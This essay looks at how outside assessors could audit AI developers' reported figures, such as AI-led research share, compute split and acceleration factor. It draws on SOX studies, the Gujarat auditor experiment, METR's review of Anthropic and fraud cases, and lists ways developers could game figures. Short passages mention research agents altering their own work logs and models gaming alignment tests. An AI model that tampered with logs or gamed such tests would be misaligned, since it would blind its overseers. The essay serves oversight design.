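Requiring executives to sign off on figures does little by itself. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to certify their accounts under oath. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), by Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, found no significant share-price reaction at companies that certified on time or at those that did not. Investors had apparently already worked out which accounts to distrust.

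Section 404 had larger effects, good and bad. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, the threshold below which companies did not have to comply at first. Those above it reported more conservative earnings, which suggests that their managers were less able to inflate earnings. They also paid their auditors substantially more, and on balance the requirement reduced the market value of these small companies.

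John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They found that compliance costs had fallen over time and that financial reporting had probably improved, but that the research was inconclusive on whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs.

Smaller companies must report on their controls but never had to get an auditor's opinion on them. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that this exemption saved the companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of the companies reported that their controls worked when they probably did not, and by the study's estimate, leaving the flaws in place reduced those companies' later earnings by $719 million.

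The cost argument is weak for frontier developers, since fees that hurt a company worth $75 million would be negligible for one with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue. For these developers, the time of the engineers who would have to build and explain the records is scarcer than money. The misreported controls are a more useful lesson for a drafter, because they suggest that outsiders need to check a developer's claim that its logs are reliable.

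### Logs behind an AI-led share and a compute split

An auditor can only test what a company has recorded. To audit an AI-led share, the auditor would need a register of research tasks that includes, for each one:

- the original request, its time and the person who made it
- the AI model and version that did the work
- every later human message or edit, so that the auditor can count corrections
- the final approval
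- an estimate of the hours a person would have needed, made before anyone rates the task
- the rating, and the name of the rater.

Suppose the example developer's register contains 300,000 hours of work, and the developer rates 90,000 of them as AI-led, which gives its reported 30%. The auditor draws 200 of the 300,000 hours at random, so a 40-hour task is 40 times as likely to come up as a one-hour task. The developer had rated 60 of the 200 as AI-led. The auditor finds that 12 of these had more than one correction and should not count, and that two of the other 140 should. The developer has overstated its share by 10 hours in 200, or five percentage points.

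That result comes with a margin of error. With 14 disagreements in the sample, the standard error is

√((14/200 − 0.05²) / 200) ≈ 0.018,

so the true overstatement is probably between 1.4 and 8.6 points. If the regulator tolerated errors of up to three points, a sample of 200 could not show that the developer had exceeded the limit. A sample of 800 with the same pattern of errors would narrow the range to between 3.2 and 6.8 points, which would be enough.

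An auditor who samples tasks from the register cannot find work that was never entered in it. Agents log nearly everything they do, but a researcher who designs an experiment on a whiteboard may leave no record. If the register missed 50,000 hours of human-led work, the true AI-led share would be 90,000/350,000, or about 26%. To find such gaps, the auditor would trace other records, such as payroll hours and merged code, back to the register.

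A compute split needs similar treatment. The software that schedules jobs on a developer's chips can record how many chips each job used, for how long, and for what purpose. The developer should label the purpose when it submits the job, and the system should record anyone who later changes the label. The auditor then compares the total with invoices from cloud providers and records from the company's own data centres.

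Suppose the invoices show 10 million chip-hours in a quarter, the job logs account for 9.4 million, and 600,000 of the logged chip-hours carry a safety label. Safety work received 6% of the total if none of the unlogged chip-hours went to safety, and 12% if all of them did. The gap between the invoices and the logs is small relative to the total, but it is as large as the amount labeled as safety work.

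Research agents may be able to write to the systems that log their work, so an agent could alter the evidence by accident or on purpose, a problem accountants rarely face. The developer should copy the logs to storage that neither the agents nor the research teams can change. If it can't show that it has done so, its executives should report a material weakness.

### What an outside assessor can promise

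Accountants offer several kinds of engagement, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Engagement | What the assessor does | What the assessor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Tests records and controls until the risk of missing a material error is low | The figures are right in all material respects |
| Limited assurance | Mostly asks questions and looks for figures that do not fit | Nothing came to the assessor's attention to suggest a material error |
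| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out specific steps settled in advance | A list of findings, with no opinion |

An annual audit of company accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. A review of quarterly accounts gives something closer to limited assurance. A lender might order agreed-upon procedures to find out whether the goods on a borrower's stock list are in the warehouse, without wanting an opinion on the borrower's business.

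Both kinds of assurance require criteria, which are the standards the assessor checks the figures against. An auditor can say that revenue is right because accounting standards define when a sale counts. International assurance standards require criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability is the hardest requirement for AI metrics to meet, because different assessors with the same evidence should reach reasonably consistent results. Anthropic conceded that the boundary between AI that collaborates and AI that leads is subjective, so an auditor today could check the arithmetic behind its 26% but could not give a useful opinion on whether 26% was right. Before requiring such an opinion, a regulator could have two teams independently rate the same few hundred tasks and publish how often they agreed.

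Lawmakers have phased in assurance elsewhere. California's 2023 law on corporate greenhouse gas emissions, SB 253, requires limited assurance on a company's own emissions at first and reasonable assurance, the stronger check, from 2030. The EU planned a similar step for sustainability reports but dropped it when it narrowed the directive that requires them. A drafter who eventually wants reasonable assurance should put its start date in the statute.

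### The Gujarat experiment

Good criteria do not help if the assessor has a reason to ignore them. A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best test of what happens when a regulator removes that incentive, a two-year experiment with the industrial pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

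Gujarat already required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The experiment covered 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
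- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that matched the repeat measurements.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the false reports were due to their incentives, not a lack of skill.

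Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action once the regulator received accurate readings.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because nearly all of them were introduced together. Its setting also differs from AI development in important ways. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a pool of interchangeable auditors, who measured a physical quantity against a fixed limit. Few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and one that spends a month learning the company's systems will not want to stop after one report.

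Central payment would be the easiest to apply to AI developers. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer into a common fund, choose the assessor and pay it from that fund. Repeat measurement should work too, since a second team could re-rate a fifth of the tasks the first team checked. Random assignment would be awkward with only three or four qualified assessors, but the regulator could rotate them every few years.

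### Inspecting the assessors

Until 2002, US accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years. Its inspectors pick particular audits and go through the auditor's working papers.

Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whose governments barred the board's inspectors. Auditors that the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after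 inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the reported earnings more.

Inspections can be corrupted too. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, partly through people the firm had hired from the board. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

No public body inspects the organisations that assess AI developers. An AI law could give a regulator the right to read an assessor's working papers, including material the developer kept out of the published report. Reviewing these papers would be inexpensive with so few assessors, and it would give someone other than the developer and its assessor a chance to notice poor work.

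### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR came closer than any other outsider to auditing an acceleration factor when it worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

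Anthropic gave METR internal figures on training methods, computing power, headcount and AI use, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it could examine Anthropic's scores for them but could not rerun the tests, even though the scores helped raise the estimated acceleration.

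Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark evidence gave a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions. Brinsa adds that METR thought most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A financial auditor could usually settle a discrepancy like that by checking the underlying records, but METR could not, because the dispute is about what the benchmarks measure.

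The cause of the acceleration was even harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it by about 20%. METR thought those factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

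Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that even a quickly prepared experiment may have to wait for a training run, and that running more experiments does not guarantee a useful result. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more of them. So the polls could be roughly accurate about individual tasks and still be weak evidence of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

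Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned review of how its computing power was divided between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as lack of time. But METR spent weeks on the much harder question of acceleration and did not verify the compute split, which is one of the easier figures to audit. In a mandatory system, the regulator should decide which figures the assessor checks.

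### Evidence that readers could not see

Because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The undisclosed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

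Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions but conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. In a post that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

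Investors never see a financial auditor's working papers, but they can rely on the audit opinion because the auditor applies published standards and a public inspector can read the papers. METR's assessment is weaker than an audit because it had neither safeguard, not because of secrecy alone. METR had to devise its own methods and ask the public to trust how it had applied them to hidden evidence. A law could provide for both published standards and public inspection, whatever its rules on redaction.

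METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report shows why an assessor should judge the evidence separately from the conclusion. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because Anthropic's staff survey was flawed.

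METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only that evidence. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An assessor who had given only a verdict on the risk would have approved the report, and Anthropic would have had less reason to improve its survey.

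METR could find the survey's flaws because it saw material behind the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions an internal review of the report, results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration, the survey questions, and details of how the company followed up with respondents. A reporting law should give assessors a right to such records, because a published average doesn't show the problems that METR found.

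### How independent is METR?

AP called METR an independent monitoring group. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff and too many ties to the company, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable personal ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

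One member of the assessment team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The US accounting profession's code goes further by requiring auditors who are discussing a job with a client to leave the engagement until the discussions end. An AI law could copy that rule, but so few people are qualified that an assessment team would sometimes lose the person who best understood the evidence.

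The need for access can put the same pressure on an unpaid assessor that fees put on the Gujarat auditors. METR had no fee to lose, but it needed Anthropic's permission to do the work, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The terms of that access varied within a few weeks. For its evaluation of the Mythos 5.1 model, METR (2026) drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and a point of methodology, but readers had to take that on trust.

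Newer terms address part of Gyges's criticism. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-level access, and states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that the team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and limited redaction to narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

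Anthropic compares this arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fails, as Gyges argued before the terms came out, because the AI assessors lack the inspectors' authority. A bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave, and only a statute could give AI assessors the same security.

### Are the methods ready?

METR's difficulties at Anthropic support a more basic objection. In September 2026, Cotra argued that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to game them. Cotra wants outside groups to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them, and to publish as much of the evidence as possible.

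That openness would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. Outsiders can't tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one if the evaluator publishes only a verdict. When it explains its evidence and methods, other scientists can dispute its interpretation, although they still have to trust that it hasn't invented the data. Cotra admits that limited staff and redactions make complete openness impossible.

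Measurement is also getting more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported this in November in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure*. An opinion on last year's benchmark could give readers false confidence about this year's models.

Cotra's objection is persuasive for claims about the risk of losing control and the cause of an acceleration, but much less so for chip-hours, because an assessor can compare a job log with an invoice without a science of loss of control. A regulator that waited for that science would miss years in which it could have found false or careless figures. Agreed-upon procedures suit this early stage because the assessor reports only the findings from each step. The regulator could specify, for example, that the assessor trace 100 large computing jobs to invoices, re-rate 200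 task-hours, and recalculate the acceleration factor from the developer's data.

A developer might advertise these checks as more than they are. The phrase "independently verified" in a press release about safety would mislead readers if the assessor had only added up chip-hours. Whenever a developer mentions a check, the law should require it to name the figures the assessor checked and link to the full findings. The law should also allow open-ended investigations like METR's, since a fixed list of procedures would not have produced an estimate of how much AI contributed.

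### What assessors could verify now

A first reporting rule could require the following checks, starting with the figures that existing methods handle best.

| Figure | Main evidence | Check available now |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing and research staff | Invoices, contracts and payroll | Reasonable assurance |
| Total computing power used | Invoices and data-centre records | Reasonable assurance |
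| Split of computing power by purpose | Job logs and their labels | Agreed-upon procedures, then limited assurance |
| Share of AI-written code that a person reviewed | Code repository | Agreed-upon procedures, then limited assurance |
| Permission list | Access settings on the company's systems | Agreed-upon procedures |
| AI-led share | Task register and a re-rated sample | Agreed-upon procedures |
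| Acceleration factor | Benchmark scores for public and internal models | Recalculation under several assumptions |
| Cause of an acceleration | Experiments, interviews and internal analyses | Expert judgement, with no assurance |

Verifying the spending figures would take almost no new work at a listed company, because its auditor already tests the same invoices and payroll. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had consistently separated research from other costs.

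Assessors can also easily take counts from code repositories, but a correct count can still mislead. Anthropic cautioned that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and said it does not reward staff for producing more of them. For the review rate, an assessor can confirm that a named person approved a change and how long they had it open, but not that they understood it. Talking with a few reviewers about changes they approved would help the assessor judge their understanding.

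To verify the acceleration factor, the assessor should be able to run the tests on a sample of the developer's internal models, which METR did not do. This would check the scores but would not settle which index to use, so the assessor should publish the results under several indices and assumptions, as METR did.

It may be a long time before anyone can give assurance about what caused an acceleration. A developer could gather better evidence by giving some teams new models a few weeks later than others and comparing their progress. This would be hard to do well because the teams share code and ideas, and METR's trials with programmers showed how reluctant people become to work without AI. Until someone manages it, a law can reasonably require the developer to hand over what it knows, and an outside expert to give a range and explain the reasoning.

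## Anticipating how reported figures will be gamed

Gaming a reported figure means improving it without improving what it is meant to show, or while making that worse. Much gaming involves no false entries. An assessor who re-rates a sample of tasks can catch a developer that mislabels its work, but would miss one that rearranged the work so that accurate labels produced the figure it wanted.

A developer could game a reported figure in three ways. It could choose a favourable measurement, for example by calculating its acceleration factor with several benchmark indices and reporting the lowest result. It could change how or when it records work, perhaps by labelling routine product testing as safety research or moving a large job into the next quarter. Or it could change how the work is done. For example, if a task stops counting as AI-led once a person has made two corrections, an engineer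 could send the agent an unnecessary second correction.

A change in conduct isn't gaming if it improves what the figure measures. The owners whose mines had fewer injuries after they disclosed their safety records did what the rule's supporters hoped for.

### The gap below zero earnings

If companies never managed their earnings, about as many should report a tiny loss as a tiny profit. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few small losses and small falls in earnings, and unusually many small profits and small rises. They estimated that 30% to 44% of the companies that would otherwise have reported a small loss had managed their earnings into a profit.

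Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, measured the gap for every year from 1987 to 2019. They compared the number of US companies with losses of up to 0.5% of their stock market value to the number a smooth curve would predict. In 1991, 68% fewer companies than predicted had losses this small, and 60% more than predicted had profits this small.

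Some researchers doubt that manipulation explains the gap. Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that the gap comes partly from dividing earnings by share price. Companies that lose money tend to have lower share prices, so the division moves small losses further from zero. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that neither the gap nor its later disappearance depended on such effects. The gap vanished soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made the Act look like a success.

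Chardonnens and colleagues dispute the timing. In the late 1990s, many internet companies with almost no revenue listed their shares at very high valuations. Their losses were small relative to those valuations, so they filled the gap without any other company becoming more honest. When companies with less than $2 million in sales were excluded, the gap shrank gradually from the 1990s and reappeared in some later years. One possible reason is that in 1995 the New York Stock Exchange stopped treating profits as an important condition for staying listed, but the study could not establish the cause.

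If the exchange's rules did matter, companies avoided small losses partly because a small loss had consequences that a small profit did not. A safety law with a sharp threshold would create the same incentive. Phasing in the precautions would give developers less to gain from an estimate just under the threshold.

### What executives admit

Researchers cannot tell from patterns in published accounts what managers intended, so some have asked the managers. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed financial executives at 401 companies. It found that 78% would give up some of the company's economic value for smoother earnings, and about 80% would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. Most would also avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' forecasts for the quarter.

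Only about 10% of the executives approached responded, and they described what they would do, which may differ from what they had done. But executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to harm their own companies. Respondents also said they avoided starting to publish figures that might be hard to keep publishing. AI developers may hesitate to publish metrics voluntarily for the same reason.

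In *Earnings Quality*, Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013) surveyed 169 finance chiefs of public companies, who estimated that about 20% of companies misrepresent their performance in any given period, typically by about 10% of earnings per share, without breaking accounting rules. These are opinions about other companies, and the survey's response rate was about 5%, so the true rate could be quite different.

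The finance chiefs also thought that 40% of the manipulation made earnings look lower. A company that has already met this year's target can hold back some profit for a weaker year, and a company certain to miss its target can report all its bad news at once. Officials should expect at least as much understatement from AI developers near a safety threshold.

### From accounting choices to real decisions

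Stricter checks on accounts seem to have shifted earnings manipulation from accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, to real business decisions. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that manipulation through estimates rose from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then fell significantly. Manipulation through real decisions had been declining before the Act and rose after it. Other things changed after the Enron scandal too, so the Act may not have been the only cause. But the executives Graham and colleagues surveyed around the same time also preferred real actions to accounting adjustments.

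Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, looks for three actions that raise reported profit: discounts that bring sales forward, cuts in discretionary spending, and overproduction. Overproduction works because accounting rules spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million, each unit costs another $10 to make, and the company sells 100,000 units. If it makes only those 100,000, each costs $20 and the cost of sales is $2 million. If it makes 200,000, each costs $15 and the cost of sales is $1.5 million. Reported profit rises by $500,000, and the company has 100,000 extra units that it may never sell.

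An auditor could approve every entry in those accounts. Similarly, if assessors became good at catching mislabelled research tasks, a developer could instead change how its staff work, which may do more harm than mislabelling. For example, it could discourage engineers from correcting agents to raise its AI-led share.

### Wells Fargo's cross-selling ratio

Wells Fargo, a large US bank, regularly told investors how many products, such as accounts and credit cards, its average household customer held. The average was a little above six in the mid-2010s, and the bank's slogan for raising it to eight was "going for gr-eight". Managers turned that goal into sales targets for branch staff, and some staff met them by opening accounts customers had not asked for.

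In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles because employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the practice in roughly five years, and a later review found up to 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle federal investigations, including $500 million for misleading investors about its cross-sell ratio, the number of products per customer household.

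The misconduct did customers a lot of damage but may have barely changed the ratio. The bank estimated that the suspect accounts it had identified by early 2017 changed the ratio by less than 1%, though that estimate excluded accounts that customers had agreed to but did not need. An auditor who tolerated errors of a few per cent could have approved the figure while the misconduct continued.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. A developer that set its teams quotas for AI-led work would encourage engineers to give agents tasks they should have done themselves and to leave the agents' mistakes uncorrected. A reporting law should therefore require developers to state whether any reported metric affects pay, promotion or team budgets.

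### Nate's automation rate

Prosecutors allege that Albert Saniger, the founder and chief executive of the New York start-up Nate, made up an automation rate. Nate sold an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025), filed that April, alleges that Saniger raised more than $42 million from investors between 2019 and 2022 by lying about how well the AI worked.

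In February 2020 a potential investor asked Saniger how often a person had to step in to complete an order. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, excluding problems such as declined cards and assuming "a user base that fairly represents the entire world". The SEC alleges that contract workers, including some in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021 an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

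Saniger also allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors whose orders they should complete quickly. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which announced parallel criminal charges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, also alleges that he restricted access to a dashboard showing the real rate and called the data a trade secret.

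Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test*, a June 2026 review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November, making a trial before 2027 unlikely. The firm calls the case the first about AI disclosure to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

If the allegations are true, a demonstration would have been worse than no check, because staff knew which orders the investors had placed. Investors could have found the problem by comparing the number of orders with the call centre's invoices. An assessor of AI research should therefore choose which tasks to examine after the staff have finished them, and should see the payments to outside contractors.

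The SEC has brought several other cases over false AI claims. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 for advertising AI capabilities they did not have. That June, according to Chambers' *Litigation 2025*, the agency charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million. The former head of Kubient, which sold AI software for detecting advertising fraud, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

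The closest case involving a listed company may be the 2025 settlement with Presto Automation. Presto had claimed that its drive-through voice system eliminated human order-taking, but people still had to help with most orders. KJK's *AI in the Financial System* (2026) contrasts this settlement with those against the two advisers.

In all these cases, the SEC alleged a wide gap between the claim and the facts. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes lower headline enforcement numbers and a focus on fraud and manipulation. With that focus, the SEC would probably not pursue a developer that reported an AI-led share of 24% when a fair rating would have given 28%.

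### Gaming routes for an AI developer

A drafter can prepare for small distortions by considering how a developer would produce them and which other record would then look wrong.

| Route | Likely direction | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling work between levels | AI-led share up for investors, down near a safety threshold | Corrections and human time per 100 hours of work |
| Inflating merged code | AI-written share up | Share of AI-written lines still in use after 90 days |
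| Moving compute between categories | Safety share up, internal agent use down | A full split that adds up to 100%, compared with job logs and customer bills |
| Choosing the baseline period or benchmarks | Acceleration factor up for investors, down near a threshold | Results under several indices, with equal effort spent on testing each model |
| Delaying the date a model counts as in internal use | Later, if duties start on that date | The model's first ordinary research work in the usage logs |

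A developer can change its AI-led share without changing any work, simply by dividing the work into tasks differently. Suppose a 40-hour task at the example developer needed three corrections. The company's definition allows only one, so none of the 40 hours counts as AI-led. If an engineer had entered the work as four 10-hour tasks, with no more than one correction in each, all 40 hours would have counted. Merging small tasks would lower the share in the same way. The correction rate is 7.5 per 100 hours however the engineer divides the work, so officials should see that rate beside the share.

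AI's share of merged code is even easier to inflate. If AI wrote 800,000 of the million lines a developer merged, adding 600,000 lines of automatically generated test files would raise its share from 80% to 87.5%. Counting the lines still in the codebase after 90 days would expose files the developer soon deleted, but not useless files it kept. A developer that wanted a lower share could have engineers submit an agent's code under their own names. An assessor could detect this by comparing the code with the agent's logs.

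More code can also leave less human attention for each line. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had increased while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments per line were far lower for accounts that run fleets of agents. But padding the code with trivial lines would also reduce comments per line, even if reviewers worked just as hard. Chan and colleagues also recommend recording when someone discovers each defect. A rise in serious defects found after the code was in use would be better evidence that reviewers were missing them.

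The purpose of a computing job is often debatable. A developer that used 10 million chip-hours could raise its safety share by four percentage points by relabelling 400,000 chip-hours of routine pre-release testing as safety research. If it had to publish every category, its testing share would fall by the same amount, and officials could ask why.

Timing can also distort the split. Anthropic's published safety share came from a single sample week in July. There is no sign that Anthropic picked a flattering week, but a developer that knew the week in advance could schedule its safety work for it. The report should cover the whole quarter, or the regulator should choose the sample week after it has passed.

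A developer that wanted to hide how much its own agents do could record their computing as customer use. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with external use to separate automation from ordinary company growth. Recorded customer use should also match what customers were billed for.

Even if the regulator fixes the benchmarks and baseline period, developers can influence scores through how they run the tests. A model usually does better with more attempts, more computing power or better tools. A developer could overstate its acceleration by giving its new model these advantages and relying on old, careless tests of earlier models, or understate it by putting little effort into testing the new model. Private test questions would expose a developer that had trained its model on the published ones, but not one that had tested it half-heartedly, which is another reason for assessors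 to rerun some of the tests.

Some duties depend on when a developer starts using a model internally. A developer could postpone them by calling the model experimental while hundreds of engineers use it every day. Outsiders may notice signs of internal use, as Willison did in OpenAI's spending figures, but they cannot establish when it began. A law could say that internal use begins once a model has done 1,000 hours of research work, excluding tests of the model itself. It should count close variants together, since otherwise a developer could use one for 900 hours and then switch to the next.

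### Why a bunching test would fail

Regulators might hope to detect gaming as Burgstahler and Dichev did, by looking for reports that bunch on the favourable side of a threshold. The test works well with enough reports. Suppose regulators somehow had 5,000 reported acceleration factors and a threshold of 2. Without gaming, 300 would lie between 1.8 and 1.9, 280 between 1.9 and 2, and 260 between 2 and 2.1. If 90 developers whose factors were just above 2 found a way to report a factor just below it, there would be 370 reports between 1.9 and 2 and only 170 between 2 and 2.1.

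| Reported factor | Without gaming | With gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 1.9 | 300 | 300 |
| 1.9 to 2.0 | 280 | 370 |
| 2.0 to 2.1 | 260 | 170 |

The standard test compares the number just below the line with the average of its two neighbours. Here that average is (300 + 170)/2 = 235, so there are 135 more reports than expected. If *N* is the total number of reports, *A* the number just below the line and *B* the number in the two neighbouring bands together, the standard error is

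√(*A*(1 − *A*/*N*) + ¼*B*(1 − *B*/*N*)).

With *N* = 5,000, *A* = 370 and *B* = 470, the standard error is about 21.2. The excess of 135 is therefore about 6.4 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. The test overstates the gaming. Only 90 reports moved, but each move also reduced the number above the line, which lowered the average used for comparison. Chardonnens and colleagues used a smooth curve partly to avoid this problem.

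Five developers reporting every quarter would produce 40 reports in two years. If the same proportion gamed their figures, about three reports would fall just below the line, two or three in the band beneath that, and one or two in the band just above the line. The excess would shrink to 6.4/√125, or about 0.6 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance.

The regulator would need about 470 reports for the excess to reach the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, which would take almost 24 years. If only half as many developers gamed their figures, it would need nearly 1,800 reports, or about 88 years. Both estimates are too low, because one developer's successive reports are not independent. Even among more than 3,000 companies, the earnings gap varied from year to year, with 41% fewer small losses than expected in 2010 and only 15% fewer in 2011.

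### Checks that work with few developers

With only 20 reports a year, officials can examine every one that falls near a threshold. The law should require developers to keep every estimate they calculate, including those they reject. If a developer's analysts produced factors of 2.1, 2.05 and 1.96 in the same week and the developer reported 1.96, officials could ask why it chose that method. They would learn more from the answer than from any statistical test on 40 reports.

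The finance chiefs in Dichev and colleagues' survey suggested two common warning signs of manipulated earnings, which were earnings that kept diverging from cash flows and results out of line with those of similar companies. Because there are so few AI developers, comparing a reported figure with the underlying resources is more promising than comparing companies. Cash is harder to invent than profit, which depends on many judgements. Similarly, human hours and chip-hours are harder to invent than an AI-led share, because they leave records elsewhere while the share depends on someone's rating.

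A drafter should therefore pair each metric with a second one that would move the wrong way if a developer gamed the first. Suppose the example developer's AI-led share falls from 30% to 24% just before a rule takes effect at 25%. Over the same period, human time falls from 40 to 34 hours per 100 hours of work, and the share of computing used by research agents rises from 15% to 19%. If AI were really leading less of the work, one would expect people to spend more time on it and agents to use less computing. The mismatch justifies re-rating a larger sample of tasks, though it doesn't prove gaming, because better tools might have made human work faster.

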